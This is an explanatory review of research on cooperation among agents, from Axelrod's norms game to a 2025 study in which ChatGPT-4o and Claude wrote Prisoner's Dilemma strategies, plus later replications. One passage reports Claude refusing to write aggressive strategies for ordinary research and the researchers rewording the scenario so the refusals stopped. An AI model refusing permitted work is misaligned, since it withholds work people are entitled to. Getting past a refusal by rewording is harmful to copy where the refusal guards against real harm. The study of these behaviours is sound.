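# Michael Luck's co-authored research on cooperation among language-model agents

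## Earlier work on norms and incentives among programmed agents

Michael Luck, a computer scientist, has worked on software agents since the 1990s. King's College London's staff page *Professor Michael Luck* lists norms, trust and reputation among his research areas. He spent 17 years at King's, where he was founding director of its Institute for Artificial Intelligence, before moving to the University of Sussex in 2023 as Deputy Vice-Chancellor and Provost. The University of Bristol has announced that he will take the same post there from 30 November 2026. In January 2025 he and three co-authors published an experiment in which large language models wrote strategies for a game of cooperation. The experiment draws on older research, some of it co-authored by Luck, on how selfish programs can come to cooperate.

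In this field, an agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in a shared setting and affect one another. Luck's papers often use file-sharing networks as an example. Each user's program can download files from the others, but uploading uses bandwidth, and no one controls the network. If every program only downloads, there will soon be no files to download. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all do so. A norm is a rule of behaviour that the members of a group expect one another to follow and may enforce. A norm for file sharing might be "upload what you have downloaded".

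### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the best-known social dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate they get 3 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both follow this reasoning, they get 1 each when they could have had 3.

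*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023), which Luck co-authored, turns this into a general test. A game is a strict social dilemma if the group's total rises whenever a player switches to cooperation, but each player does better by defecting, and everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The game above meets this definition, and its total is 2 with no cooperators, 5 with one and 6 with two.

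Repeating the game can change which strategy scores best, because players can respond to earlier moves. Tit-For-Tat, the most famous strategy for the repeated game, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. A player who always defects against it scores 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 7 after three rounds, compared with 9 for steady cooperation. Alternating between defection and cooperation is a cleverer way to exploit it, but the player then scores 5 and 0 in turn, an average of 2.5 per round. Steady cooperation is a best reply to Tit-For-Tat if, after each round, the game has a fixed chance of at least two-thirds of continuing.

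Repetition may not sustain cooperation if the players know which round is last. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so both players defect in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Willis and colleagues add that it can be hard to tell when a partner is shirking, and that repetition makes cooperative outcomes possible but doesn't rule out selfish ones.

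### Axelrod's norms game

Tit-For-Tat also relies on there being one offender and one victim. In a larger group, a single defection may hurt everybody a little, and each victim would rather leave the retaliation to someone else. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, who had made his name with the two-player game, simulated a group in his 1986 paper *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*. In a later note on that paper, Axelrod (2006) recalled knowing well that two-person games give only a partial account. Most of Luck's work on norms with Samhar Mahmoud and others starts from the 1986 paper.

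*An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2010) describes the model's rules. Each of the 20 agents has two traits, boldness and vengefulness, each set to one of eight evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. In every generation, an agent gets four chances to defect. Each chance has a randomly drawn probability that any given onlooker will notice, and the agent defects if its boldness exceeds that probability. Defecting raises its score by 3 and lowers every other agent's by 1. An agent that notices punishes the defector with a probability equal to its vengefulness. The punishment lowers the defector's score by 9 and the punisher's by 2.

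In the selection step, agents that score at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies in the next generation, agents a standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. The program holds the population at 20. Each bit of a strategy has a 1% chance of being copied incorrectly, which introduces new strategies.

An agent with boldness 3/7, or about 0.43, has a chance to defect that each of the other 19 agents will notice with probability 0.3. It defects and gains 3. If the others have an average vengefulness of 0.5, then on average 19 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 2.85 of them will punish it, which reduces its payoff by 25.65 and leaves it 22.65 worse off. The punishers also lose 2 each, about 5.7 in total, while an agent that notices but doesn't punish avoids that loss. Selection therefore works against boldness first and, once defections are rare, more slowly against vengefulness.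 When average vengefulness has dropped below about 0.06, the same defection yields a net gain.

Axelrod ran the game five times, for 100 generations each. One run ended with low boldness and high vengefulness, which counts as a norm against defection. In two runs both traits ended low, and in the other two boldness was high and vengefulness almost zero.

Axelrod's answer was a metanorm, a norm that members should also punish those who fail to punish a violation. Each punishment still takes 9 points from the target and 2 from the punisher. In the example, an agent that sees the defection and ignores it now faces 18 possible punishers, of whom 2.7 will act on average, so it can expect to lose 24.3 points, compared with 2 for punishing the defector. With this addition, Axelrod's runs did end in high vengefulness and low boldness. At the same visibility, however, an agent loses less by ignoring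 the defection when average vengefulness is below about 0.04, so metanorms can protect an existing willingness to punish but do little for a group that has lost it.

### How the norm collapses

Mahmoud and colleagues ran the game without metanorms for 1,000,000 generations and found that a hundred generations had been too few to judge the outcome. All ten runs ended with defection everywhere and no punishment. Each time, boldness fell first and then vengefulness, leaving a cooperative population that no longer punished defection. Eventually a copying error produced one bold agent, which defected freely and whose copies took over. An error in the opposite direction does not reverse the collapse, because a lone vengeful agent among defectors has to do all the punishing, and each punishment lowers its own score.

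Metanorms made collapse rarer, but how much rarer depended on how the program handled generations in which nobody defected. An earlier re-implementation by another team had found collapse in nearly 70% of 1,000 runs, while Mahmoud, Luck and their co-authors found it in 128 of 1,000 runs of the same length. They attributed the difference to this case. When nobody defects, every score is zero, so the average and standard deviation are also zero, and Axelrod's rule, taken literally, counts every agent as a high scorer that leaves two copies. The program must then draw 20 survivors at random from 40, so vengefulness changes by chance. In one such draw, average vengefulness fell from 0.71 to 0.55. Mahmoud and colleagues let each agent leave one copy in this case, which seems closer to what Axelrod intended, and most of the collapses disappeared.

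The rate of copying errors also mattered, though the paper does not explain why. Collapse was most common at an error rate around 0.005, where it occurred in 80% of runs, and it did not occur at 0.0001. There were only ten runs at each rate, so these percentages are rough. Removing errors altogether did not guarantee a norm either. The outcome was then fixed within the first generation, and some populations stayed both bold and vengeful, defecting and punishing indefinitely. These results weaken Axelrod's original conclusion but do not overturn it. They are also a warning that the copying rule in evolutionary simulations of cooperation can matter as much as the strategies.

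### Neighbours, penalties and budgets

In the later papers, agents learn from their own results instead of copying more successful agents. Each agent keeps separate tallies of its results from defecting, punishing and choosing not to punish, and adjusts its boldness and vengefulness accordingly. Agents therefore don't need to know the private traits of more successful ones, which they could rarely observe in a real network.

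Axelrod's agents could all potentially see each other. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *Establishing Norms with Metanorms over Interaction Topologies*, put them on networks where an agent hurts, sees and punishes only its neighbours. On a ring of 51 agents, two neighbours each were too few to establish a norm. With four, boldness stayed near zero, and vengefulness kept rising as neighbours were added, up to about 30 each. Population size made no difference between 51 and 1,001 agents, so the outcome on a ring apparently depends on how many others can punish an agent. Replacing some links with random long-distance ones lowered vengefulness, because agents then had to defend the norm in several neighbourhoods at once.

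Norms were harder to establish in scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have very many links and most agents have between two and four. No norm emerged in 1,000 runs with 1,000 agents each. Hubs see so many defections that punishing them lowers the hubs' own scores, so they become less vengeful, until they are punished for failing to punish and become more vengeful again. The less connected agents score better than neighbouring hubs, and since agents revise their traits only when they score below their neighbours' average, these agents hardly learn. Mahmoud and colleagues solved this with a learning rule under which an agent changes more the more it has lost, and violations then died out.

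Even so, the willingness to punish remained moderate on these networks, between 0.4 and 0.7 in the baseline runs reported in *Efficient Norm Emergence through Experiential Dynamic Punishment* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2012). They proposed replacing the fixed penalty of 9 with one based on the offender's recent record. The punisher multiplies the share of remembered occasions on which the offender defected by the number of those defections, then by a basic unit. One defection in ten gives a penalty of 0.1 units, while ten in a hundred gives a full unit, because they reasoned that keeping up the same rate for longer marks a persistent offender.

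Vengefulness rose to between 0.7 and 0.9. Penalties started high, reaching about 54 for a bold agent with few neighbours, and dropped after a few occasions because the agent had stopped defecting. The scheme worked even with a basic unit of 1, whereas a fixed penalty of 1 failed. It was slower with that unit, taking about 140 metapunishments to make a reluctant punisher comply, compared with 25 with the larger unit.

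All of these agents could punish as often as they liked, at a loss to themselves. Mahmoud, Miles and Luck (2016), in *Cooperation Emergence under Resource-Constrained Peer Punishment*, gave each agent a punishment budget that refilled every round. With 12 units to spend and fixed punishments at 2 units each, the norm held on rings with up to 12 neighbours per agent and failed beyond that. With 8 units the limit was 8 neighbours, and with 6 units it was 6. In each case the norm survived only while an agent had enough units to punish half its neighbours once per round. Past that point the populations were both vengeful and bold, as agents were willing to punish but had run out of units.

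Basing penalties on the offender's record made the budget go somewhat further. Agents solved the problem by dividing their budgets by their number of neighbours, then spending more on those who defected more than the local average. This worked at every ring size tested, up to 18 neighbours. The gain was larger on scale-free networks, where fixed punishment needed at least 50 units, record-based punishment 10, and the budget-aware version 4. Each penalty may be smaller than the gain from defecting, but the neighbours' penalties add up.

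### Sharing rewards instead of punishing

Willis and colleagues point out that norms are difficult to introduce, that some do not benefit society, and that selfish agents may punish cooperators. Strangers also have no shared expectations to enforce. Instead of relying on norms, Willis and colleagues propose a contract, made before the game starts, under which each player keeps a share *s* of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level of a game is the largest share that players can keep while cooperation remains each player's better move, whatever the others do.

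In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, mutual cooperation still gives each player 3, since each passes the same amount to the other. A player who defects against a cooperator keeps only 5*s*, so cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5*s*, or *s* ≤ 0.6. Against a defector, a player gets 5(1 − *s*) by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is at least as good when *s* ≤ 0.8. Cooperating is therefore at least as good whatever the other player does when *s* is at most 0.6.

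| A player's move and the other's | Keeps all | Keeps 0.7 | Keeps 0.6 | Keeps 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a cooperator | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defects against a cooperator | 5 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Cooperates with a defector | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Defects against a defector | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The paper's definition requires cooperation to be strictly better, and at exactly 0.6 a player facing a cooperator is indifferent, so 0.6 is a limit that players must stay below. Willis and colleagues treat their own example the same way, a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 4 where this one pays 5 and has a level of 3/4. At 0.7 in the present game, as the table shows, the best reply to a cooperator is still to defect, while the best reply to a defector is to cooperate.

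The contract needs a reward that all players value equally and some way to make the promise binding, which in practice means courts, self-executing code or a reputation worth keeping. It doesn't need memory or retaliation, and the level is the same for any known number of rounds. How much each player can keep also depends on who shares with whom. In one three-player version, a cooperator's gift of 3 goes to only one of the other two. Each player can then keep at most 3/5 if everyone shares equally, or 3/4 if each shares only with the player whose choice affects it.

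Algebra of this kind is impractical for games with thousands of moves, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated the level by experiment in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. Their agents were small neural networks that learned from rewards by trial and error, whereas the agents in the norms papers followed hand-written rules. None of these studies used a language model. Willis, Du and colleagues first trained the agents to be selfish, then made them share more and more of their rewards until the group's total reward was about as high as it would go.

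In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples from patches that never regrow once stripped bare. When trained selfishly, they stripped the patches. The group averaged 295 apples when agents kept 33% of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29%, so the self-interest level lies between those two shares. In Clean Up, where somebody has to leave the apples and clean a river before more will grow, the level was slightly lower, between 25% and 29%. One agent became a full-time cleaner and earned only from the others' shares. A seven-player contract never needs to go below one-seventh, about 14%, because at that point every agent is maximising the group's total.

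These estimates come from five training runs per game with a single learning method. Agents that had not already learned to be selfish reached cooperation while keeping slightly more than the estimated level, so the estimates probably reflect what it takes to escape selfish behavior more than what it takes to avoid it.

In the third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing did not help. One kind of mushroom rewards only the eater and another rewards everybody. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, and over time even a purely selfish agent got more reward from the communal kind, so the game only looks like a dilemma. Agents that trained in a full group from the start did not learn this, because the benefit arrived many steps later, and they kept eating the selfish kind.

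## January 2025: language models write strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked the large language models (LLMs) behind ChatGPT and Claude to write strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, then played the strategies against one another. In the norms papers, researchers had written the agents' rules by hand. Willis, Du and colleagues wanted to know whether agents instructed to be aggressive would outscore agents instructed to cooperate. If the aggressive agents score higher, people who deploy agents have a reason to ask for aggression, and competition could push a whole system towards mutual defection.

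Luck wrote the full paper with Richard Willis and Yali Du of King's College London and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and King's. Willis, Du and Leibo published a three-page version without Luck, *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation* (2025), at AAMAS, the annual conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. The short version covers only ChatGPT-4o, while the full paper also covers Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are long superseded, so the results are a poor guide to current ones.

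### Why the models wrote whole strategies

Most earlier studies showed a model the history of a game and asked for its next move. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, did this in Rock-Paper-Scissors with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model played ten rounds against an opponent that followed a simple pattern, such as always playing the same move, cycling through all three, or copying the model's previous move. A win scored 2 and a tie 1, so random guessing averages 1 per round. GPT-3 scored about the same as random guessing even when the opponent never changed its move. GPT-4 did much better against some patterns and grew more confident with more evidence, but Fan and colleagues concluded that the models missed many simple patterns.

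Failing to notice that an opponent is copying your previous move is a serious weakness in the Prisoner's Dilemma. That opponent is playing Tit-For-Tat, and a player who misses this can't know that each defection will lead the opponent to defect in the next round.

Willis and colleagues therefore asked for a complete plan in ordinary language, which they turned into a Python program. The program receives the history of the match and returns "cooperate" or "defect", so it can still react to its opponent. Many of the plans included a search for repeating patterns up to a fixed length, and the resulting code detected them. A written strategy also has a safety advantage, since a user can read, test and reject it before it runs.

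*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up without Luck, points out that having a model write a strategy in advance also takes much less computation than asking it for every move. A tournament among 75 strategies has 2,775 matches, and at 1,000 rounds each that comes to 5.55 million moves. The drawback is that the model isn't consulted during the match, so it can't revise the strategy if a situation arises that the code doesn't cover.

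### From prompt to program

Each prompt specified an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude for the strategy. There were three styles of prompt. The Default prompt described the game and requested a strategy with the given attitude. Refine started from a Default strategy, had the model list the strategy's faults, and then had it rewrite the strategy to take that criticism into account.

The Prose prompt avoided the language of game theory. It described one of four situations with the same structure as the Prisoner's Dilemma, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, and asked for a general approach. The model was told about the game only afterwards, and then converted its approach into a strategy for it. Despite this wording, both models came up with recognisably game-theoretic strategies.

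The experiment produced 450 strategies, 25 for each combination of model, prompt style and attitude. The researchers had ChatGPT-4o convert all of them into Python, including Claude's, so that differences in coding skill would not affect the comparison. They checked every program for safety before running it. They fixed a buggy program by hand if its intended behavior was clear, and otherwise deleted the strategy and generated another.

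These choices are reasonable, but they could have let the researchers, and ChatGPT-4o as translator, influence the results. In the 2026 follow-up, each model coded its own strategies, and faulty logic was kept provided the program ran. The follow-up also used four synonyms for each attitude, so that a result would not depend on the associations of a single word like "aggressive".

One of the original Prose scenarios was about academic scientists who could share findings with a colleague or hide them. Claude frequently refused to write an aggressive strategy for it. The researchers needed a full set of aggressive strategies, so they moved the scenario to commercial engineering, and the refusals stopped being a problem. Those refusals were arguably the most direct sign of a cooperative preference in the experiment, but they don't show up in any of the scores. Refusing also seems to have depended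 heavily on the setting, since the choice was much the same in both versions.

### How often the strategies cooperated

The researchers then ran round-robin tournaments among the 75 strategies for each model and prompt style, repeating them 20 times to calculate average payoffs. They first checked that the strategies behaved as requested. Under the Default prompt, ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies cooperated with one another in nearly every round (a rate of 1.00 after rounding). Its aggressive strategies cooperated with one another in 30% of rounds and with cooperative opponents in 26%. The cooperative strategies responded by cooperating less, in 37% of rounds against aggressive opponents.

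Claude's cooperative and aggressive strategies differed even more. Cooperative pairs cooperated in 99% of rounds. When an aggressive strategy met a cooperative one, the aggressive side cooperated in 15% of rounds and the cooperative side in 16%. Aggressive strategies cooperated slightly more with each other, in 21% of rounds, partly because some tried cooperating after a run of mutual defection. Unlike ChatGPT-4o's strategies, Claude's often compared their running total with the opponent's before choosing a move.

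Willis and colleagues entered the strategies in a tournament with 11 standard algorithms written by people, including Tit-For-Tat and one that chooses at random. Each attitude had one entrant, which picked one of its 25 strategies at random before every match. Over 200 repetitions, both models' cooperative and neutral entrants did well and their aggressive entrants did poorly. ChatGPT-4o's aggressive entrant did markedly better with strategies from the Refine prompt. The researchers add that aggressive strategies might do better against different opponents, which is plausible because a field with more unconditional cooperators would be easier to exploit.

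### Winning the match and earning less

The table shows the average payoff per round when aggressive and cooperative strategies met. Steady mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 3, and steady mutual defection gives 1.

| Model and prompt | Aggressive against aggressive | Aggressive against cooperative | Cooperative against aggressive | Cooperative against cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
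| ChatGPT-4o, Default | 1.81 | 2.09 | 1.55 | 3.00 |
| ChatGPT-4o, Refine | 2.20 | 2.57 | 2.53 | 2.99 |
| ChatGPT-4o, Prose | 1.65 | 2.29 | 2.08 | 2.82 |
| Claude, Default | 1.56 | 1.42 | 1.41 | 2.99 |
| Claude, Refine | 1.87 | 2.18 | 2.10 | 2.86 |
| Claude, Prose | 1.64 | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.64 |

Under the Default prompt, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies scored 2.09 points per round against its cooperative ones, which scored 1.55. A cooperative strategy facing the same cooperative opponents earned 3.00, so a user who switched from cooperation to aggression would have outscored the opponent but earned almost a point less per round.

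The cooperation rates and payoffs imply that both sides defected in about half of the rounds in these matches and both cooperated in about an eighth. The aggressive side defected alone in about a quarter, scoring 5 each time, and the cooperative side defected alone in the remaining eighth, presumably mostly in retaliation. The aggressive side won because it defected alone more often than its opponent, but its average was still low because it scored only 1 in about half of the rounds.

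Against an aggressive opponent, however, an aggressive ChatGPT-4o strategy written under the Default prompt earned 1.81 and a cooperative one only 1.55, so aggression was the best reply. Willis and colleagues saw a danger in this, because if everyone is already aggressive, nobody gains by being the first to stop. The same was true of Claude's Default strategies, which earned 1.56 with aggression and 1.41 with cooperation.

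Otherwise, Claude's aggressive Default strategies did no better than the cooperative strategies they faced. Both scored about 1.4 because both defected in roughly three-quarters of the rounds. The researchers concluded that Claude was worse than ChatGPT-4o at writing effective aggressive strategies.

### Does self-critique make aggression more viable?

Willis and colleagues' main warning is about the Refine prompt. They argue that self-critique improved the aggressive strategies but did little for the others, and that a smaller gap between aggression and cooperation could be dangerous because it makes aggression more viable.

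Under the Default prompt, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 2.09 points per round against cooperative ones, 0.91 fewer than cooperative strategies earned against each other. Under the Refine prompt, which adds self-critique, the aggressive strategies earned 2.57, and the gap fell to 0.42.

However, the cooperative strategies gained more than the aggressive ones. Their payoff in the same matches rose from 1.55 to 2.53, which cut the aggressive strategies' lead from 0.54 points to 0.04. Averages that high are only possible if the aggressive strategies cooperated in at least about 55% of the rounds, compared with 26% before. Self-critique therefore seems to have improved these strategies mainly by making them less aggressive. In the short version, Willis, Du and Leibo also attribute the improvement to increased cooperation by the aggressive strategies.

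Refine also meant that aggression was no longer the best reply to aggression. Against an aggressive ChatGPT-4o strategy, another aggressive one now earned 2.20 and a cooperative one 2.53. For Claude, the figures were 1.87 and 2.10.

Self-critique also harmed Claude's other strategies. Neutral strategies playing each other earned 2.98 under the Default prompt but 2.50 under Refine, so the narrowing in Claude's case came partly from a drop in the top scores.

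The payoffs of these two models therefore only weakly support the warning, and the population simulations gave mixed results. The warning fits at least one later model better. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) reports that, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Refine raised the payoff of aggressive strategies against cooperative ones by about one point per round, while the cooperative side gained less than a quarter of a point.

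### Moves that go wrong

In a second set of matches, the researchers gave each player's chosen move an independent 10% chance of flipping to the opposite move. This noise represents mistakes in carrying out a decision, and it makes defection ambiguous because an opponent that defected may have meant to cooperate.

Accidental defections make some loss unavoidable, even between two players who always intend to cooperate. Both moves go through as intended in 81% of rounds, and each player scores 3 points. In 9% of rounds, a player defects by accident while the other cooperates, scoring 5 points. In another 9%, the player cooperates while the other defects by accident, scoring 0. Both defect by accident in the remaining 1%, scoring 1 point each. Each player's average score per round is 0.81 × 3 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.89.

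Tit-For-Tat does much worse against itself. One accidental defection provokes a retaliation, which provokes another, and the two players take turns defecting until another accident changes the pattern. In the long run, all four combinations of moves are equally common, and the average payoff is (3 + 5 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 2.25.

Pairs of cooperative ChatGPT-4o strategies earned 2.62 under the Default prompt, about midway between these two benchmarks. Claude's earned 2.07, less than plain Tit-For-Tat. Willis and colleagues infer that around half of the rounds in Claude's matches were mutual defection. That estimate is slightly too high, because an average of 2.07 at 10% noise implies at most 42%, but Claude's cooperative strategies clearly forgave too little. They often compared total scores, which may have contributed, because an accidental defection puts the opponent 5 points ahead and can look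 like exploitation.

Refine did not help Claude here, with cooperative pairs scoring 2.05, but the Prose prompt raised their score to 2.51. The researchers suggest that Claude was better at allowing for accidents when it thought about a realistic situation. However, all three attitudes scored about the same under the Prose prompt, so the strategies may just have become more alike.

With noise, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive Default strategies no longer did better than its cooperative ones against aggressive opponents, earning 1.52 points per round compared with 1.69. But aggression towards cooperative opponents now lost only 0.45 points per round, down from 0.91. With Claude's Refine strategies, the loss was only 0.03. Differences that small mean little, because the same 25 strategies per attitude play in every tournament. Repeating the tournament 20 times evens out the luck within matches, but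 another 25 strategies from the same prompt could have scored differently.

### Neutral strategies that cooperate

The neutral strategies were almost the same as the cooperative ones. Most strategies of both kinds opened with cooperation and then followed something like Tit-For-Tat. Under the Default prompt, they cooperated with each other in 98% or 99% of rounds for both models. Without noise, ChatGPT-4o's neutral and cooperative strategies earned payoffs within 0.07 of each other against the same kind of opponent under all three prompts. Claude's payoffs differed by up to 0.17 under Refine.

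Willis and colleagues suggest that either the models had trouble telling the two attitudes apart in this game, or they leaned towards cooperation even when asked to be neutral. Another possible explanation is that Tit-For-Tat usually scores well, so a model with no preference for cooperation might write something similar to get a good score. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

The researchers guess that a cooperative bias, if there is one, comes from fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to human instructions and values. They did not test this. A direct test would compare the same model before and after fine-tuning, but the versions of ChatGPT-4o and Claude from before fine-tuning are not public.

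Later researchers have made the comparison with open models, and the evidence so far is mostly against the guess. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, tracked which move Llama-3-8B favoured in the Prisoner's Dilemma at each layer. Before instruction tuning, the probability of cooperation rose to about 99% and stayed high through the final layer. In the tuned version it rose similarly, but the last layer reduced it to about 39%. In this model, the tendency to cooperate existed before tuning, and tuning weakened it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest that the model learned it from human writing. They compared only one pair of models this way.

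Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested seven families of small open models in *Coopshift*, with each model playing 200 rounds against copies of itself. When the models could see the last 40 rounds, the fine-tuned versions cooperated less on average than the originals in all six two-choice games. In a three-player game related to the Prisoner's Dilemma, the originals cooperated about 54% of the time and the fine-tuned versions between 9% and 16%. A rate near 50% may reflect aimless choice more than a preference for cooperation, so the result is better evidence that fine-tuning can reduce cooperation than that the originals were cooperative.

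In both studies the models chose one move at a time, and neither included ChatGPT-4o or Claude, whose fine-tuning may have worked differently. Developers' training does seem to matter. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the company behind a model explained more of the variation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. Fine-tuning could explain this, but so could differences in the original training data. The bias may also have been partly specific to the older models. In *CoopEval* (2026), modern models nearly always defected when nothing in the set-up encouraged cooperation, and GPT-4o was the exception.

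## Which strategies spread through a population, and what newer models did by 2026

How well an aggressive strategy scores depends on how many other players are aggressive. ChatGPT-4o's aggressive Default strategies earned little against cooperative opponents but were the best reply to one another, so it was impossible to tell from the payoffs alone which attitude would take over a group. Willis and colleagues therefore ran a Moran process, a simulation from population genetics in which players that score well leave more copies of themselves.

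### How the simulation works

Each population had 12 players, all using strategies that the same model wrote under the same prompt style. Each player had a fixed attitude and, as in the tournament against human-written algorithms, drew a new strategy for every match.

In each step, every player plays a 1,000-round match against each of the other 11. The program then picks one player to copy, with probability proportional to its total score, and one to remove, with all 12 equally likely. The copy takes the removed player's place. This continues until all 12 players have the same attitude. The paper's example run began with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players. The neutral players died out first, and after 29 steps only aggressive ones were left.

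For each model and prompt style, with and without noise, Willis and colleagues ran 100 simulations from an equal start (four players of each attitude) and 100 from an aggressive majority (eight aggressive players and two of each other attitude). If all three attitudes scored the same, each would win in proportion to its starting share, so aggression would win about 33% of the runs from an equal start and 67% from an aggressive majority.

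The copying represents newcomers who favour whatever has worked for others, which is a crude model of how people choose agents. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) points out that the Moran process has no decision step, because animals can't choose which traits they inherit. Unlike a user, a player in the simulation can't work out which attitude would do best against the current mix.

### A tipping point at eight players

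ChatGPT-4o's Default payoffs show how the starting mix affects the outcome. When the three types start in equal numbers, an aggressive player meets three aggressive, four cooperative and four neutral opponents, and averages (3 × 1.81 + 4 × 2.09 + 4 × 2.26) / 11 = 2.08 points per round. A cooperative player averages (4 × 1.55 + 3 × 3.00 + 4 × 2.99) / 11 = 2.47, and so does a neutral player. The program therefore copies an aggressive player about 30% of the time but removes one 33% of the time, a small disadvantage that adds up over many steps.

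With eight aggressive players, an aggressive player averages (7 × 1.81 + 2 × 2.09 + 2 × 2.26) / 11 = 1.94, the same as the cooperative and neutral players. With nine, aggressive players average 1.91 and the others 1.81, but with seven, aggressive players average 1.98 and the others 2.07.

These averages also give a rough prediction of the chance that aggression takes over. Let *r*ⱼ be the other players' average payoff divided by the aggressive players' average when *j* players are aggressive. Starting from *i* aggressive players, the predicted chance is the sum 1 + *r*₁ + *r*₁*r*₂ + … with *i* terms, divided by the same sum with 12 terms. If cooperative and neutral players count as one type, the formula gives about 21% from the equal start and 61% from the majority start. The simulations gave 14% and 66%, and both differences are small enough to be random variation.

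Claude's Default strategies had a different tipping point. The aggressive ones earned so little that two cooperative or neutral players could outscore ten aggressive players. A cooperative or neutral player did worse than the aggressive majority only when it was the last one left.

### What 100 runs can show

The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with only aggressive players.

| Model and prompt | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
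|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, Default | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| ChatGPT-4o, Refine | 19 | 28 | 49 | 63 |
| ChatGPT-4o, Prose | 13 | 23 | 35 | 60 |
| Claude, Default | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude, Refine | 16 | 37 | 50 | 60 |
| Claude, Prose | 14 | 17 | 41 | 61 |

With 100 runs, chance alone can easily move these percentages by nine points either way. Results of 28% and 37% are therefore compatible with 33%, and anything from 58% to 75% is compatible with 67%. (The three shares reported for ChatGPT-4o's Default majority add up to 102%, so the 66% may also be slightly off.)

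Without noise, aggression did clearly worse than its starting share in 11 of the 12 cases and roughly matched it in the twelfth, ChatGPT-4o's Default majority. It didn't clearly gain in any of the 24 cases. The paper's general conclusion that aggressive strategies tend to be at a disadvantage is sound for these two sets of strategies.

Noise usually made populations more likely to end up aggressive. Willis and colleagues suggest that aggression can then pass for an accident, but much of the change has a simpler explanation. In these data, noise lowered the payoff of mutual cooperation, which mostly removed cooperation's advantage without giving aggression one. The attitudes then earned similar amounts, so chance decided more of the runs. With noise, Claude's Refine strategies would average 2.03 points per round for aggressive players, 2.06 for cooperative and 2.12 for neutral from an equal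 start. The runs ended 37% aggressive, 34% cooperative and 29% neutral, which is close to an even split.

### The warning about self-critique

The paper's conclusion singles out ChatGPT-4o with the Refine prompt, which uses self-critique, as having a "significant risk" of aggressive equilibria, especially from an aggressive majority. Without noise, the chance of that outcome from an aggressive majority was 49%. This is high, but well below the 67% expected if aggression had no disadvantage, and below the 66% under the Default prompt. An all-aggressive population also earned more under Refine than under Default, at 2.20 points per round compared with 1.81.

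Claude's results fit the warning better. From an equal start, Refine raised Claude's share of aggressive endings from 4% to 16%, which is more than chance would explain. From a majority start, Refine raised it from 36% to 50%.

### What the simulation leaves out

Selection in these runs acts on attitudes, so an unusually good aggressive strategy can't spread by itself. Willis and colleagues chose this because they wanted to model the typical result of a prompt. Real users would copy the best strategy they could find, and the average of 25 strategies is a poor estimate of how well that one would do.

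There is also no mutation, so an attitude that dies out never returns. This could matter, because in million-generation runs of Axelrod's norms game, a single copying error could end cooperation. The players can't send messages or punish a player for defecting against someone else, so neither norms nor metanorms can develop. All 12 players use the same model, while a real market would mix several.

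### Eight newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the experiment in May 2026 with four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) added four models from Chinese companies in August. Both studies used 500 runs per case, which cuts the margin of error to about four percentage points. The table shows the percentage of runs without noise in which the whole population ended up aggressive, first from an equal mix and then from an aggressive majority.

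| Model | Default | Refine | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 / 12 | 23 / 59 | 5 / 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 / 24 | 21 / 56 | 24 / 65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 / 36 | 27 / 62 | 19 / 60 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 / 22 | 4 / 28 | 12 / 46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 / 37 | 16 / 44 | 13 / 48 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1 / 19 | 12 / 43 | 14 / 36 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 / 17 | 13 / 38 | 18 / 57 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 / 45 | 23 / 55 | 21 / 70 |

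The general conclusion from 2025 still holds. When the strategies started with equal shares, aggression finished clearly below 33% in all 24 cases. When aggression started with a majority, it finished clearly below 67% in 22 of 24 cases, and the other two results (65% and 70%) are within the margin of error.

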